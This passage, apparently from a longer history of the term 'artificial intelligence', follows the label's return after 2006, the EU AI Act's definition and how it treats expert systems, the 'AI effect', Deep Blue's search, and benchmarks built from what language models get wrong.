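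The evidence that people avoided the term is therefore largely anecdotal. The anecdotes come from two countries and from government, universities and industry, and nobody in these accounts denies it, so it is reasonable to believe that many people did avoid the term. But the anecdotes don't show what proportion did. Estimating that would require following the same researchers through the 1980s and 1990s and comparing the titles of their grants, papers and job descriptions. The evidence for business rules is better, because it includes the published algorithm, the products built on it and the sale of its inventor's company.

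Markoff described the avoidance as past in an article about AI's recovery. In the same year, the journalist Heather Havenstein published a report titled "Spring comes to AI winter".

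## 2006 to 2026: the name returns and the line moves

The recovery that Markoff and Havenstein reported in 2005 did not immediately change what machine learning researchers called themselves. As late as 2011, few of them wanted to help Michael Wooldridge choose papers for the main European AI conference. Within about ten years, companies, journalists and many of the researchers were calling machine learning "AI". European lawmakers then had to decide whether a program built from handwritten rules still counted as AI.

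### How quickly usage reversed

In a history of AI published in 2021, Wooldridge wrote that "many machine learning experts nowadays would be surprised and possibly irritated" to find their work labeled AI, because they thought of AI as a long list of failed ideas. Thomas Haigh quotes the remark in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, and comments that it may have been true when Wooldridge wrote it but was already false when the book came out.

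Haigh also quotes Wooldridge's complaint about internet chatbots: "Chatbots of this kind are not AI." Wooldridge meant programs that detect a keyword and answer from a canned script, as Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA did at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA picked keywords out of the user's input and put them into questions, as a psychotherapist might. ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, uses a large language model instead, so Wooldridge's exclusion does not apply to it. But few users distinguish chatbots by how they work. Haigh observes that chatbots now define AI for users and investors, and that anyone at his university who mentions AI almost certainly means programs that generate text or images.

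The change in vocabulary began before ChatGPT. In the critical essay *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Katz (2017) counted how often academic and media sources used the phrase "artificial intelligence". Its use surged from the late 2000s and rose most sharply in 2013, after "big data" and "machine learning" had become popular. Katz quotes a technology executive who wrote in 2014 that the phrase had suddenly appeared in presentations, headlines and even a Facebook earnings meeting, as if it were perfectly harmless.

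Business customers followed a little later. BigDATAwire (2017) reported that by May 2017 "artificial intelligence" was the seventh most common search on the website of Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. Some 18 months earlier, it had not been in the top 100. Gartner was by then warning about "AI washing", in which software vendors exaggerate how much AI their products contain. In the 1990s, by contrast, the merged expert systems company Trinzic had removed the reference to artificial intelligence from its name.

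### Why machine learning took the old name

Haigh finds this unusual because the computer industry normally invents new names to make old ideas seem exciting, but here it used an old name for new technology. He is convinced that the reason is popular culture. "Machine learning" and "large language model" sound technical, but most people have met artificial intelligence many times in books, films and games. The name also makes large claims easier to believe. Haigh writes that people would ask how large language models could kill everyone, but they have all seen artificial intelligence try to do so in a *Terminator* film.

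This explains the name's appeal better than the timing of its return. The first *Terminator* film came out in 1984, and people in the industry still avoided the name in the 1990s. The name probably returned around 2013 because neural networks had started to work much better than people expected, as Haigh describes, so companies had impressive results to show to a public that knew the phrase from fiction.

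The historian Stephanie Dick wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that many machine learning theorists would not place their work in AI in the traditional sense, but that public-facing institutions, developers and corporations billed it as AI. In her view, today's AI resembles the symbolic approach in name only. Artzi, summarizing her essay, wrote that AI took over the machine learning community from outside, through funding initiatives and public communication, though Dick herself did not mention funders.

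Katz's evidence partly supports this account. He lists 11 academics whom Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Uber and Twitter recruited to lead AI laboratories, and counts their papers at NIPS, the neural network researchers' conference. Geoffrey Hinton, who went to Google, had published 58 papers there, and Yann LeCun, who went to Facebook, had published 17. The companies also began to pay for doctoral fellowships in AI. People who had built their careers at a conference outside mainstream AI were now running laboratories described as AI laboratories. Katz chose the 11 names as examples and calls the paper counts a crude indicator, so his evidence doesn't establish how common such moves were.

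Other evidence in the same essay suggests that the name came partly from within the field. The share of NIPS papers containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015, and the increase began in the 2000s, before the steepest rise in general use. This measure is imperfect because a paper can contain the phrase without describing its own work as AI, for example in the name of a university laboratory. But some insiders did adopt the label. Andrew Ng, who had 41 NIPS papers, wrote on Twitter in 2016 that AI could now automate almost anything a person can do in under a second. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, described its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, and its founders wanted the ambition associated with the old name.

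Irritated experts like those Wooldridge described were still objecting in 2021, but they could no longer keep the label off their field. Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher, complained that year that people were confused about what AI meant. According to Slashdot's *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says*, he said they credited recent progress to some kind of intelligent thought in computers. "We don't have that," he said. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon, who had helped create a deep learning framework that Amazon used, made a similar complaint in the Observer Research Foundation's *Your AI versus my AI*, warning that muddled definitions were sending the field down a dangerous path.

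These statements suggest that companies and the press did most to spread the name, and that a minority of researchers with large ambitions had wanted it all along. According to *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), neural networks achieved their greatest successes under the name "artificial intelligence" even though the symbolic side of AI had long mocked and ostracized them. Artzi thinks the name also created pressures that shaped machine learning research, much as Michie thought a substitute name had shaped what Britain's Alvey program paid for. Artzi gives no examples, so this is only a plausible suggestion.

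### The European Union's definition

Once most people used "AI" to mean machine learning, it was no longer obvious that expert systems counted as AI. The European Union had to settle this for legal purposes, because its AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, applies only to programs that meet its definition of an "AI system".

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. It may adapt after deployment. To meet explicit or implicit objectives, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs, which may be recommendations, decisions, predictions or content, must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment.

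Much ordinary software meets every part of this definition except the requirement to infer. *Recital 12*, in the Act's preamble, explains that requirement. It says the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It also names two kinds of technique that make inference possible, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The latter infer from encoded knowledge or a symbolic representation of the task, so the exclusion does not necessarily rule out expert systems such as MYCIN, even though people wrote all of its rules.

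The Commission, the EU's executive body, tried to clarify the boundary in guidelines. It published a draft on February 6, 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025). It formally adopted the text on July 29 as *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the Commission said it would update the guidelines as new cases arose.

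The Commission lists expert systems among the knowledge-based approaches and gives as a prominent example "early generation expert systems intended for medical diagnosis", which draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. That is very nearly a description of MYCIN. The Commission excludes "basic data processing" from AI. This is software that follows fixed, human-programmed rules without machine learning or logic-based inference. One of the Commission's examples is a database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month.

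### MYCIN and the overdue account

The table applies the seven parts of the definition to a MYCIN-like medical adviser and to business software that contains only the rule described earlier. That rule holds a new order over $1,000 if the customer's account is overdue.

| Part of the definition | MYCIN-like adviser | Software with the one order rule |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes |
| Some autonomy | Yes, it works out its own advice from a physician's answers | Yes, it holds the order without asking anyone |
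| May adapt after deployment | It does not adapt, but the Act does not require this | It does not adapt, but the Act does not require this |
| Objectives | Identify the organisms that need treatment and rank the therapies | Hold large new orders from customers who owe money |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Yes, by chaining through encoded medical knowledge | Probably not, because a person fixed the response in advance |
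| Type of output | Recommendation | Decision |
| Can influence an environment | Yes, through the patient's treatment | Yes, through the company's order records |

So the medical adviser is an AI system and the order software probably is not. The third row differs from Roger Schank's 1983 test, under which a program that does not learn is not AI. The Act says only that a system "may" adapt, and the Commission confirms that learning is optional.

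The order software could cross the line without any change to its engine. Suppose the company interviews its best credit manager and adds 300 rules. Some flag a customer as risky, and others use that conclusion to set a credit limit or ask for a deposit. The program now contains an expert's knowledge and chains from one conclusion to the next, two features the Commission mentions when it describes knowledge-based AI. But the Commission gives no minimum number of rules or steps, so a system with ten rules copied from a policy manual would be hard to classify.

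This treatment of expert systems makes sense, but the Commission's reasons for it are not entirely consistent. It takes "infers how to generate outputs" to refer to inference while a system is being built. That suits machine learning, in which a program derives a model from data before anyone uses the system. But MYCIN drew its inferences during the consultation, after people had written its rules by hand. The Commission fits such systems to its interpretation by saying that they "learn from knowledge" that human experts have encoded, a use of "learn" that Schank would have rejected.

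Later in the guidelines, the Commission contrasts self-driving cars with simpler software, such as "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". It does not explain how these differ from the medical expert systems it has already counted as AI, so a manufacturer would have to guess. They may be programs that look up an answer in a fixed table.

The Commission treats chess less favorably than medicine. It lists search among the knowledge-based techniques, yet it places a chess program that uses the minimax algorithm outside the definition. The program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays well. AI researchers worked on such programs from the field's earliest years. The Commission excludes them because they apply predefined rules and may adapt and generalize less well than systems that learn from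 experience. But MYCIN also applied predefined rules and did not learn from experience.

Under the guidelines, a technique could become less likely to count as AI merely because it had become established. In a passage on mathematical optimization and established statistical methods, the Commission suggests that a system may be doing only basic data processing if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". The Commission does not apply this reasoning to expert systems, although few AI techniques have been in use longer.

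The uncertainty matters little to most companies, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no duties under the Act. It matters more to makers of medical software. A MYCIN-like program sold as a medical device could fall into the Act's high-risk category, whose requirements include risk management, documentation and human oversight. Its maker would then have a financial reason to argue, as a legal matter, that the program is not real AI.

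### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The official journal published it on July 24, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment keeps the Act's definition of an AI system. In the list of definitions, it only rewrites the meaning of "safety component" and adds definitions of small and medium-sized companies.

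The Omnibus gives expert systems a more explicit place in the law. High-risk systems sometimes need approval from an outside inspection body, and each body must use codes from a new annex to state which technologies it is competent to assess. The first technology code, AIH 0101, covers "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" together with systems based on search and optimization. Machine learning, generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents have separate codes. The codes only sort programs that already meet the law's definition of an AI system, so they do not make every expert system one. But the legislators would hardly have created a code for expert systems if they thought that none qualified. As part of the law, the annex also carries more weight than the Commission's guidelines.

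The Omnibus also delayed the main requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for those connected with regulated products such as medical devices. Older high-risk systems are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly after those dates, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore have a 1990s expert system that is legally AI but does not have to meet these requirements.

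### Definitions elsewhere

Other governments draw the line elsewhere. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) reviews 100 definitions of AI from laws, national strategies and international agreements in 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions so broad that a sundial would count as AI, and another third did not define AI. Expert systems easily meet definitions that broad, so meeting them is little reason to call expert systems AI.

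Aspen Digital has grouped the definitions of AI in American policy documents into several families by origin. One family comes from the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which avoids the argument over what AI is. It would regulate "automated decision systems", defined by the effect of their decisions rather than their technical abilities. Under such a definition, a bank that refuses loans using 300 handwritten rules could not escape regulation by showing that the rules are not AI.

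### What researchers meant by AI in 2019

These legal texts do not show what researchers count as AI. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) asked researchers this question in two surveys, in May and July 2019, for *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*. The team recruited volunteers through AI mailing lists and universities and kept only those who identified as AI researchers or had published at one of five major conferences, which left 98 people in the first survey and 86 in the second.

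The first survey gave no definition of AI and asked the researchers whether each of six technologies was based on it. They mostly agreed on five. Most said yes to the voice assistant Siri (93 percent), automatic license plate readers (80 percent) and software that compares police booking photographs (74 percent). Only 11 percent said yes to infrared cameras, and none said yes to binoculars. They were more divided on the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60 percent called AI.

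Krafft and colleagues then compared the researchers' definitions with those in 40 policy documents from governments, companies and nonprofit groups. They used a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook to classify definitions by whether they concern thinking or behavior, and whether their standard is human performance or ideal rationality.

In the second survey, 65 percent of researchers chose an example definition based on an ideal standard, such as taking actions to achieve specific goals. But of the policy documents that defined AI, 57 percent emphasized resemblance to human thought or behavior. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. Krafft and colleagues worried that human-centered definitions would draw attention to hypothetical future machines and away from systems already in use.

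Only 18 people in the first survey wrote their own definition, and the two people who classified those answers initially agreed on just 56 percent of them. The second survey supports the same result more firmly because respondents picked from fixed choices. Neither survey included a question about an expert system, so the results cannot show whether researchers in 2019 would have counted MYCIN as AI. Weitzel's review is more recent, but it covers legal texts, not researchers' opinions.

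Defining AI by goals rather than human likeness does suit expert systems, whose builders at Stanford had said they were not trying to model how physicians think. Krafft and colleagues recommended a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The 2019 version covered any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, with some autonomy. MYCIN clearly fits, but so does the rule about overdue accounts. The EU's definition resembles the OECD's, and its requirement that the system "infers" now separates the two programs.

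### Whether the term names anything

The linguist Emily Bender doubts that a better definition would help. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Like Haigh, she thinks the name was marketing from the start, when the 1955 Dartmouth proposal applied it to a diverse set of problems. Today the term covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match faces and generate text.

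Bender regards these as separate, purpose-built systems, even where they share components. Grouping them under one name makes them seem like a single technology that can learn as flexibly as a person, which she sees as part of the sales pitch. She also thinks that general definitions of AI fail because they depend on human intelligence, which she considers poorly defined. Defining AI as doing something that only people could do before would include a great many machines, while defining it as doing everything people can do leaves it unclear what belongs on the list.

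Haigh agrees with much of this history. The summary of his talk *The Brand That Wouldn't Die* describes AI as a brand attached to a "rotating cast of technologies" with only loose connections to one another or to cognition. Expert systems are also good evidence for Bender's argument. MYCIN works in an almost entirely different way from a neural network that reads handwritten digits, yet people have at some time used "AI" to mean each kind of program.

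Bender grants that the phrase names a research field with its own conferences and journals, and the best reply starts from there. A field can be real without its products sharing a mechanism. Medicine includes vaccines, surgery and psychotherapy, yet people can usually tell whether something is a medical treatment. Krafft and colleagues found that researchers without a shared definition of AI likewise mostly agreed on whether particular technologies were AI. A term that people apply so consistently has some meaning, even if nobody can state it exactly.

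Bender could answer that agreement on cases does not prove that the cases have anything important in common. Gardeners agree about most weeds, although weeds are not a botanical group and a plant is a weed only because somebody does not want it there. This answer is fair, and it limits what the survey can prove. But "weed" is still a useful word for gardeners, and the EU's definition can likewise be useful if it picks out programs that need similar supervision.

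Bender's claim that all these systems are purpose-built is weaker. It is true of a chess engine or a program for predicting protein structure, but a large language model can translate, summarize and write software without a separate program for each task. Companies train such models once and then use them for many purposes, which is why the AI Act has a separate chapter on "general-purpose AI models". One part of what people now call AI is therefore more unified than her list suggests, though that part does not include purpose-built systems such as MYCIN.

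Her practical advice to say which technology is under discussion is sound whether or not the wider argument is. European legislators similarly gave expert systems and generative AI different codes, because an inspector who can check a few hundred medical rules may not know how to test a language model.

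## What happens to the record of progress when solved problems leave the field

A legislature can decide which programs count as AI from a certain date onward, but nobody has that power over the field's past achievements. Since at least 1971, people in AI have complained that their successes stop counting as AI. This complaint, known as the AI effect, offers one possible explanation of why people said expert systems were not AI, which is that the systems worked.

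Stated exactly, the claim has four parts:

- Before any machine could do a certain task, people regarded the task as a sign of intelligence or a problem for AI.
- A machine then did it.
- Afterward, people stopped regarding the task, or the program, in that way.
- They stopped because a machine had succeeded, not because they had learned something about the task.

The last part, the accusation, is the hardest to prove. Someone who sees how a program works and concludes that the task needs less intelligence than expected has good reason to change their mind.

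### Where the sayings came from

Garson O'Toole collected 15 dated versions of the idea that problems stop counting as AI once they are solved, from Bertram Raphael's 1971 remark about unsolved problems to a line the chess champion Garry Kasparov published in 2017. Two of the best known appeared in 1979. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, there was "a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking." In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

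Tesler later wrote that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." His wording is about how people think about intelligence, while Hofstadter's version is about a field of research. McCorduck was describing critics who denied that machines think, and Raphael was describing how researchers choose their problems, so any of these observations could be true without the others.

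The most quoted version today is "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore," usually credited to John McCarthy. O'Toole found this attribution in well-known books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman, who all cite a 2012 article by Moshe Vardi. The earliest attribution O'Toole could find is by the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer in October 2011, just after McCarthy's death. McCarthy may have said it in conversation, but it is a poor summary of his views on expert systems, because he wrote in 1983 that many useful ones contained a substantial amount of AI.

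Nine of O'Toole's 15 examples date from 1982 to 1985, during the expert systems boom. They give different reasons for excluding a program from AI. Anonymous jokers said that a program isn't AI if it is useful, if it works, or if you can understand how it works. These criteria would exclude different programs. The first would exclude XCON but not MYCIN, which never went into routine medical use. The third would exclude both, since anyone could read their rules. By 1988 somebody had attributed "If it works, it isn't AI" to Edward Feigenbaum.

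The jokes are good evidence that people in the field believed in the pattern, but weak evidence that it existed. O'Toole adds that the attitude may now be obsolete.

### Elaine Rich's definition

Elaine Rich turned the same idea into a definition in her 1983 textbook, describing AI as the study of how to make computers do things "at which, at the moment, people are better." (Communications of the ACM prints the last words as "machines are better", which reverses the meaning.) Rich liked the definition because it avoided philosophical disputes over the words "artificial" and "intelligence".

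The difficulty comes from the words "at the moment". They make AI in any given year the study of tasks that people do better than machines that year. Once researchers build a machine that does a task at least as well as people, the task is no longer part of AI. So the list of solved AI problems is always empty, however many problems the field solves.

In 1978 people configured the Digital Equipment Corporation's computers better than any program could, so configuration was an AI problem. By 1986 the expert system XCON was configuring nearly all orders correctly. If it did this at least as well as the people it replaced, its success had taken configuration out of AI.

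Rich was defining a field of study, though, rather than a kind of program. Few doctors now study how to cure smallpox, but medicine keeps the credit for ending it. Similarly, AI could stop working on configuration and still count XCON among its products. In a later edition, Rich and Kevin Knight called the definition "somewhat ephemeral." Adding a date, as in "things at which people were better in 1983," would fix that by giving researchers a stable list to check off.

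### What people expected of chess

Chess is the usual example of the AI effect, and a good test of it, because several people wrote in advance what a winning program would mean. Claude Shannon, later a signatory of the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1950 that a machine that played well would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor."

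In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. He thought it might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a chess computer that could not hold a conversation, beat world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½.

### How Deep Blue searched

Deep Blue chose its moves by minimax search, like the chess program that the European Commission excludes from its definition of AI. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means considering 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, lines of play.

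A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning avoids most of that work. Suppose the program has found a move that leaves it a pawn ahead even after the best reply. It then considers a different move and finds that the first reply it examines wins a bishop for the opponent. The program can drop this move without examining the remaining replies, because the opponent can already do at least that much damage. If the program always examines the best moves first, it needs to examine only 2 × 35³ − 1 lines, or about 86,000, to look six moves ahead.

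AI researchers had developed this shortcut by the early 1960s. Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, ran it on 480 custom chess chips, which together usually examined between 100 million and 200 million positions a second. In three minutes, the machine could look about 12 moves ahead on every line, and much further where one side was forcing the other's replies. It scored positions using about 8,000 features. Grandmasters helped to prepare its openings and improve its judgment, so Deep Blue, like an expert system, contained much knowledge from human specialists. Most of that knowledge was stored as numerical scores rather than if-then rules.

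On its website for the match, IBM said the short answer to whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence was "no". The company explained that earlier programs designed to mimic human thinking had not been very good at it, and that Deep Blue relied on computing power and a simpler kind of search. This is renaming, since IBM was describing its own work. The answer suited a company that sold powerful computers at a time when "AI" was unfashionable, but it was odd because the search method had come out of AI research.

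McCarthy was disappointed for a different reason. In a 1997 review for *Science*, he recalled a Russian colleague's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. They would have learned some science, he wrote, but mainly they would have "very fast fruit flies." A grandmaster considers very few positions before moving, and McCarthy thought that chess programs' need for millions of times more computation showed how little researchers understood about intelligence.

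### Whether the critics moved the goalposts

Critics arguably changed their standard for machine intelligence after a computer had met it. For decades, people had treated chess as a test of intelligence without requiring a machine to play like a human. Search had been the central method of AI since the 1950s, so its use in a chess program was no surprise. Critics who dismissed Deep Blue as "brute force" rarely said what kind of winning program would have satisfied them.

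Hofstadter's case suggests the opposite. He had claimed that championship chess requires general intelligence. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, he told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Deep Blue played at championship level but could do nothing else, so Hofstadter had to either give up his claim or say that the machine had general intelligence, a choice Shannon had foreseen in 1950. Although his remark looks like an example of the theorem he had published under Tesler's name, giving up the claim seems to have been the only honest response.

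The timing also counts against the idea that chess programs stopped being called AI only because they won. Schank wrote in 1991, six years before Kasparov's defeat, that you could buy a chess program in a toy store and that no one claimed it was AI. These programs already beat most of their owners, but Schank gave a different reason for their loss of status. Researchers had taken up chess partly because they hoped to find a general method of solving problems. They found that people solve problems by using specific knowledge, and they learned nothing from fast search through chess moves about how to represent that knowledge.

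Schank's account explains why chess lost its importance as a research problem, but it doesn't show that chess programs were not AI. The discovery that championship chess does not require general intelligence changes our understanding of chess, but Deep Blue still used AI's search methods, even if the task was easier than expected. Similarly, MYCIN's performance against Stanford's specialists suggested that a few hundred rules can handle much of the task of choosing antibiotics from a written case summary. That is a reason to reconsider what the task requires, but not to stop classifying MYCIN as AI.

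Some technologies that lost the AI label have also regained it. Schank named optical character readers, which turn printed text into computer text, as another technology that people had once called AI but no longer did. Yet in the 2019 survey by Krafft, Young and colleagues, 80 percent of AI researchers said that automatic license plate readers, which do much the same job, were based on AI. The comparison is rough, because Schank was giving his impression of general opinion and the technology had changed by 2019. It still suggests that a success that leaves the record can return to it when the AI label becomes fashionable.

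### Experiments on what makes people human

McCorduck's critics may also have wanted to keep something special for people. Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro of Stanford became interested in this possibility when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players of the board game Go. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they noticed people discussing these victories often sounded defensive and turned to what AI still could not do.

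Santoro and Monin drew up a list of 20 human attributes. They thought people shared ten of them with AI, such as using logic, using language and recognizing faces, and that the other ten, such as having a sense of humor, holding beliefs and feeling love, were distinctively human. A survey of 200 people supported the division. Respondents rated people above AI on all 20 attributes, but the gap was small for the shared ones and large for the distinctive ones.

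In the main experiment, about 800 people rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Half first read an article about an AI revolution, and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than the other group did. In further experiments, the researchers checked whether participants were guessing what the study was about, and whether other human-like things would have the same effect. They also found that a brief statement that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect. The four experiments had nearly 5,000 participants in total, according to the researchers' own summary, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

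Santoro and Monin called their result the "AI effect", but it differs from the older claim. They had also predicted that people who read about AI would think shared attributes, such as logic and language, mattered less to being human, but this did not happen. If people generally devalue an ability once a machine has it, these experiments should have been a good place to see it.

The experiments also did not ask participants whether a program was AI or whether a task required intelligence. The participants were not AI researchers, and they gave their ratings right after reading. The results therefore cannot show whether opinions shift over years. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether people who now use it or similar tools every day still feel threatened. Their work makes a defensive motive plausible for the public, but it provides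 little evidence about why a referee rejected a paper on an expert system.

### Five achievements under four rules

Which achievements count as progress in AI depends on the rule for what counts as AI. The table shows how five achievements are classified under four rules that people in this dispute have used. The scale-up rule is Schank's, and "learns" includes training on data.

| Achievement | Never done before by a machine | Learns | Scales up | Uses AI techniques |
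|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems (MYCIN, XCON) | Yes at first, no for later copies | No, people edited the rules | Within a specialty, but not to general knowledge | Yes |
| Symbolic algebra (SAINT, MACSYMA) | Yes in the 1960s | No | Within mathematics | Yes at first, then mostly mathematical procedures |
| Chess (Deep Blue) | Yes, the first match win over a world champion | No, people adjusted it between games | To similar games only | Yes, search |
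| Speech recognition (IBM's statistical method) | Yes, for large vocabularies | Yes, from recordings and text | Yes, and to translation | No by the standards of 1980, yes by today's |
| Language models | Yes | Yes in training, though usually not during use | Yes, to many tasks | No by the standards of 1980, yes by today's |

The view that Schank called "gee whiz" defines AI as whatever no machine has done before. By that definition, all five qualify when they first work but stop qualifying soon after. The field's list of past achievements is then empty, as it is under Rich's definition.

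The learning rule excludes expert systems, symbolic algebra and chess, which people in AI laboratories had worked on for decades, but includes statistical speech recognition and language models, which grew out of work that many people did not call AI in the 1980s. By this rule, AI achieved almost nothing during the expert systems boom and then succeeded suddenly, which is close to the popular story of the field. Much of that suddenness is a result of the rule.

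Judging programs by their techniques gives the steadiest record of progress, with successes in every decade since the 1960s. But this requires a list of AI techniques, and that list has changed. In 1980 it would have included rules and search but not neural networks. Today it includes neural networks, and European law still counts expert systems as AI. A historian who used only the 1980 list would have to leave out language models, which almost everyone would find absurd.

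The scale-up rule comes closest to measuring scientific progress, because it rewards methods that solve more than one problem. Deep Blue ranks low under this rule and language models rank high. Expert systems fall in between, which seems about right. The rule's weakness is that someone has to predict how far a method will extend.

### What the scale-up rule got wrong about speech

In 1974, Schank said that a program for recognizing ten spoken numbers was not AI, and his is one of the few such predictions we can check.

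He was right about that program, since storing an example of every English word would have been hopeless with the computers of the time. But later statistical systems, such as IBM's, also compared sounds with stored patterns. Many stored patterns for smaller units of sound, of which English has only about 40, and built words from those units. The general approach therefore scaled up once researchers had better units and enough data.

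Schank was more seriously wrong to expect that speech recognition would need a theory of human understanding. IBM's group managed with word counts, and language models went much further with the same basic task of choosing the next word, as Communications of the ACM points out. So a line of work that Schank would have placed outside AI led toward the programs that most people now call AI.

His question was still reasonable, since sensible researchers choose what to work on by asking whether a method will extend to harder cases. But an answer given in 1974 was a forecast, and a record of achievement based on such forecasts will need correcting.

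### Sixteen years without a Turing Award

Prizes are a more formal record of progress. AI researchers dominated the first ten years of the Turing Award, but after Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy shared it in 1994, the field did not win it from 1995 to 2010. Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that sixteen successive committees found nothing in AI to match the advances in areas such as databases, cryptography and networking.

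The gap is evidence of low standing, but much weaker evidence that researchers accomplished little in those years, because committees often honor work long after it is finished. Judea Pearl won the 2011 award for methods of reasoning about probability and causes that he had begun to develop in the 1980s. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun won the 2018 award for work on neural networks, much of it done during the gap and usually described at the time as machine learning.

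Even the length of the gap depends on what counts as AI. Leslie Valiant won the 2010 Turing Award partly for a mathematical theory of when a program can learn a rule from examples. Haigh evidently counts that as theoretical computer science. Many people now would count it as AI, which would end the gap a year earlier.

### Tests made from what models get wrong

Designers of tests for language models face Rich's problem in a new form. A test that every model passes is useless for comparing models, so designers look for questions that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Its designers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026), so low scores at its release in early 2025 were guaranteed. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the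 best score had reached 48.4 percent by February 12, 2026, compared with about 90 percent for human experts in their own subjects.

In November 2026 a team at Google published a test at the opposite extreme. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if the failure had "shock value", meaning that it would look absurd coming from such a capable system. They then wrote close variants of each starting question and grouped the questions into 136 families of four.

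To measure reliability, they had each model answer every question six times. Their main score estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. This is a severe standard. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family is right 96 percent of the time, but its score for that family is only 33 percent. This is because there are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the question it missed, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer.

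The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent on the family score. About 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

Such a test can show whether particular weaknesses persist, how consistent a model is, and which of two models is more dependable on these questions. It can also measure progress made after its designers finalized the questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so their high scores show that newer systems had overcome many of the earlier ones' weaknesses.

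The test cannot show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the team removed questions that its panel of models always got right. It also does not allow a fair comparison with people, because the team removed questions that people found hard. Four people tried each of 315 candidate starting questions, without calculators or other tools, and got 80.3 percent right. The team dropped any question that fewer than three of them solved, along with ambiguous or flawed ones. People's accuracy on the remaining starting questions was 90.8 percent, compared with 97.8 percent for the best model on a single try at the whole test. Nobody answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human score on the reliability measure. At 90.8 percent accuracy, 16 independent answers would all be correct about 21 percent of the time, although one person's repeated answers would not really be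 independent.

The categories of candidate questions that people found harder tended to be easier for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly opposite. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, where the models were weak. Kelly and colleagues wrote all the questions to make models fail, so the exact figure may not hold for other tasks. But the pattern helps explain why early researchers misjudged chess when they assumed that a task hard for people must need a great deal of intelligence in a machine.

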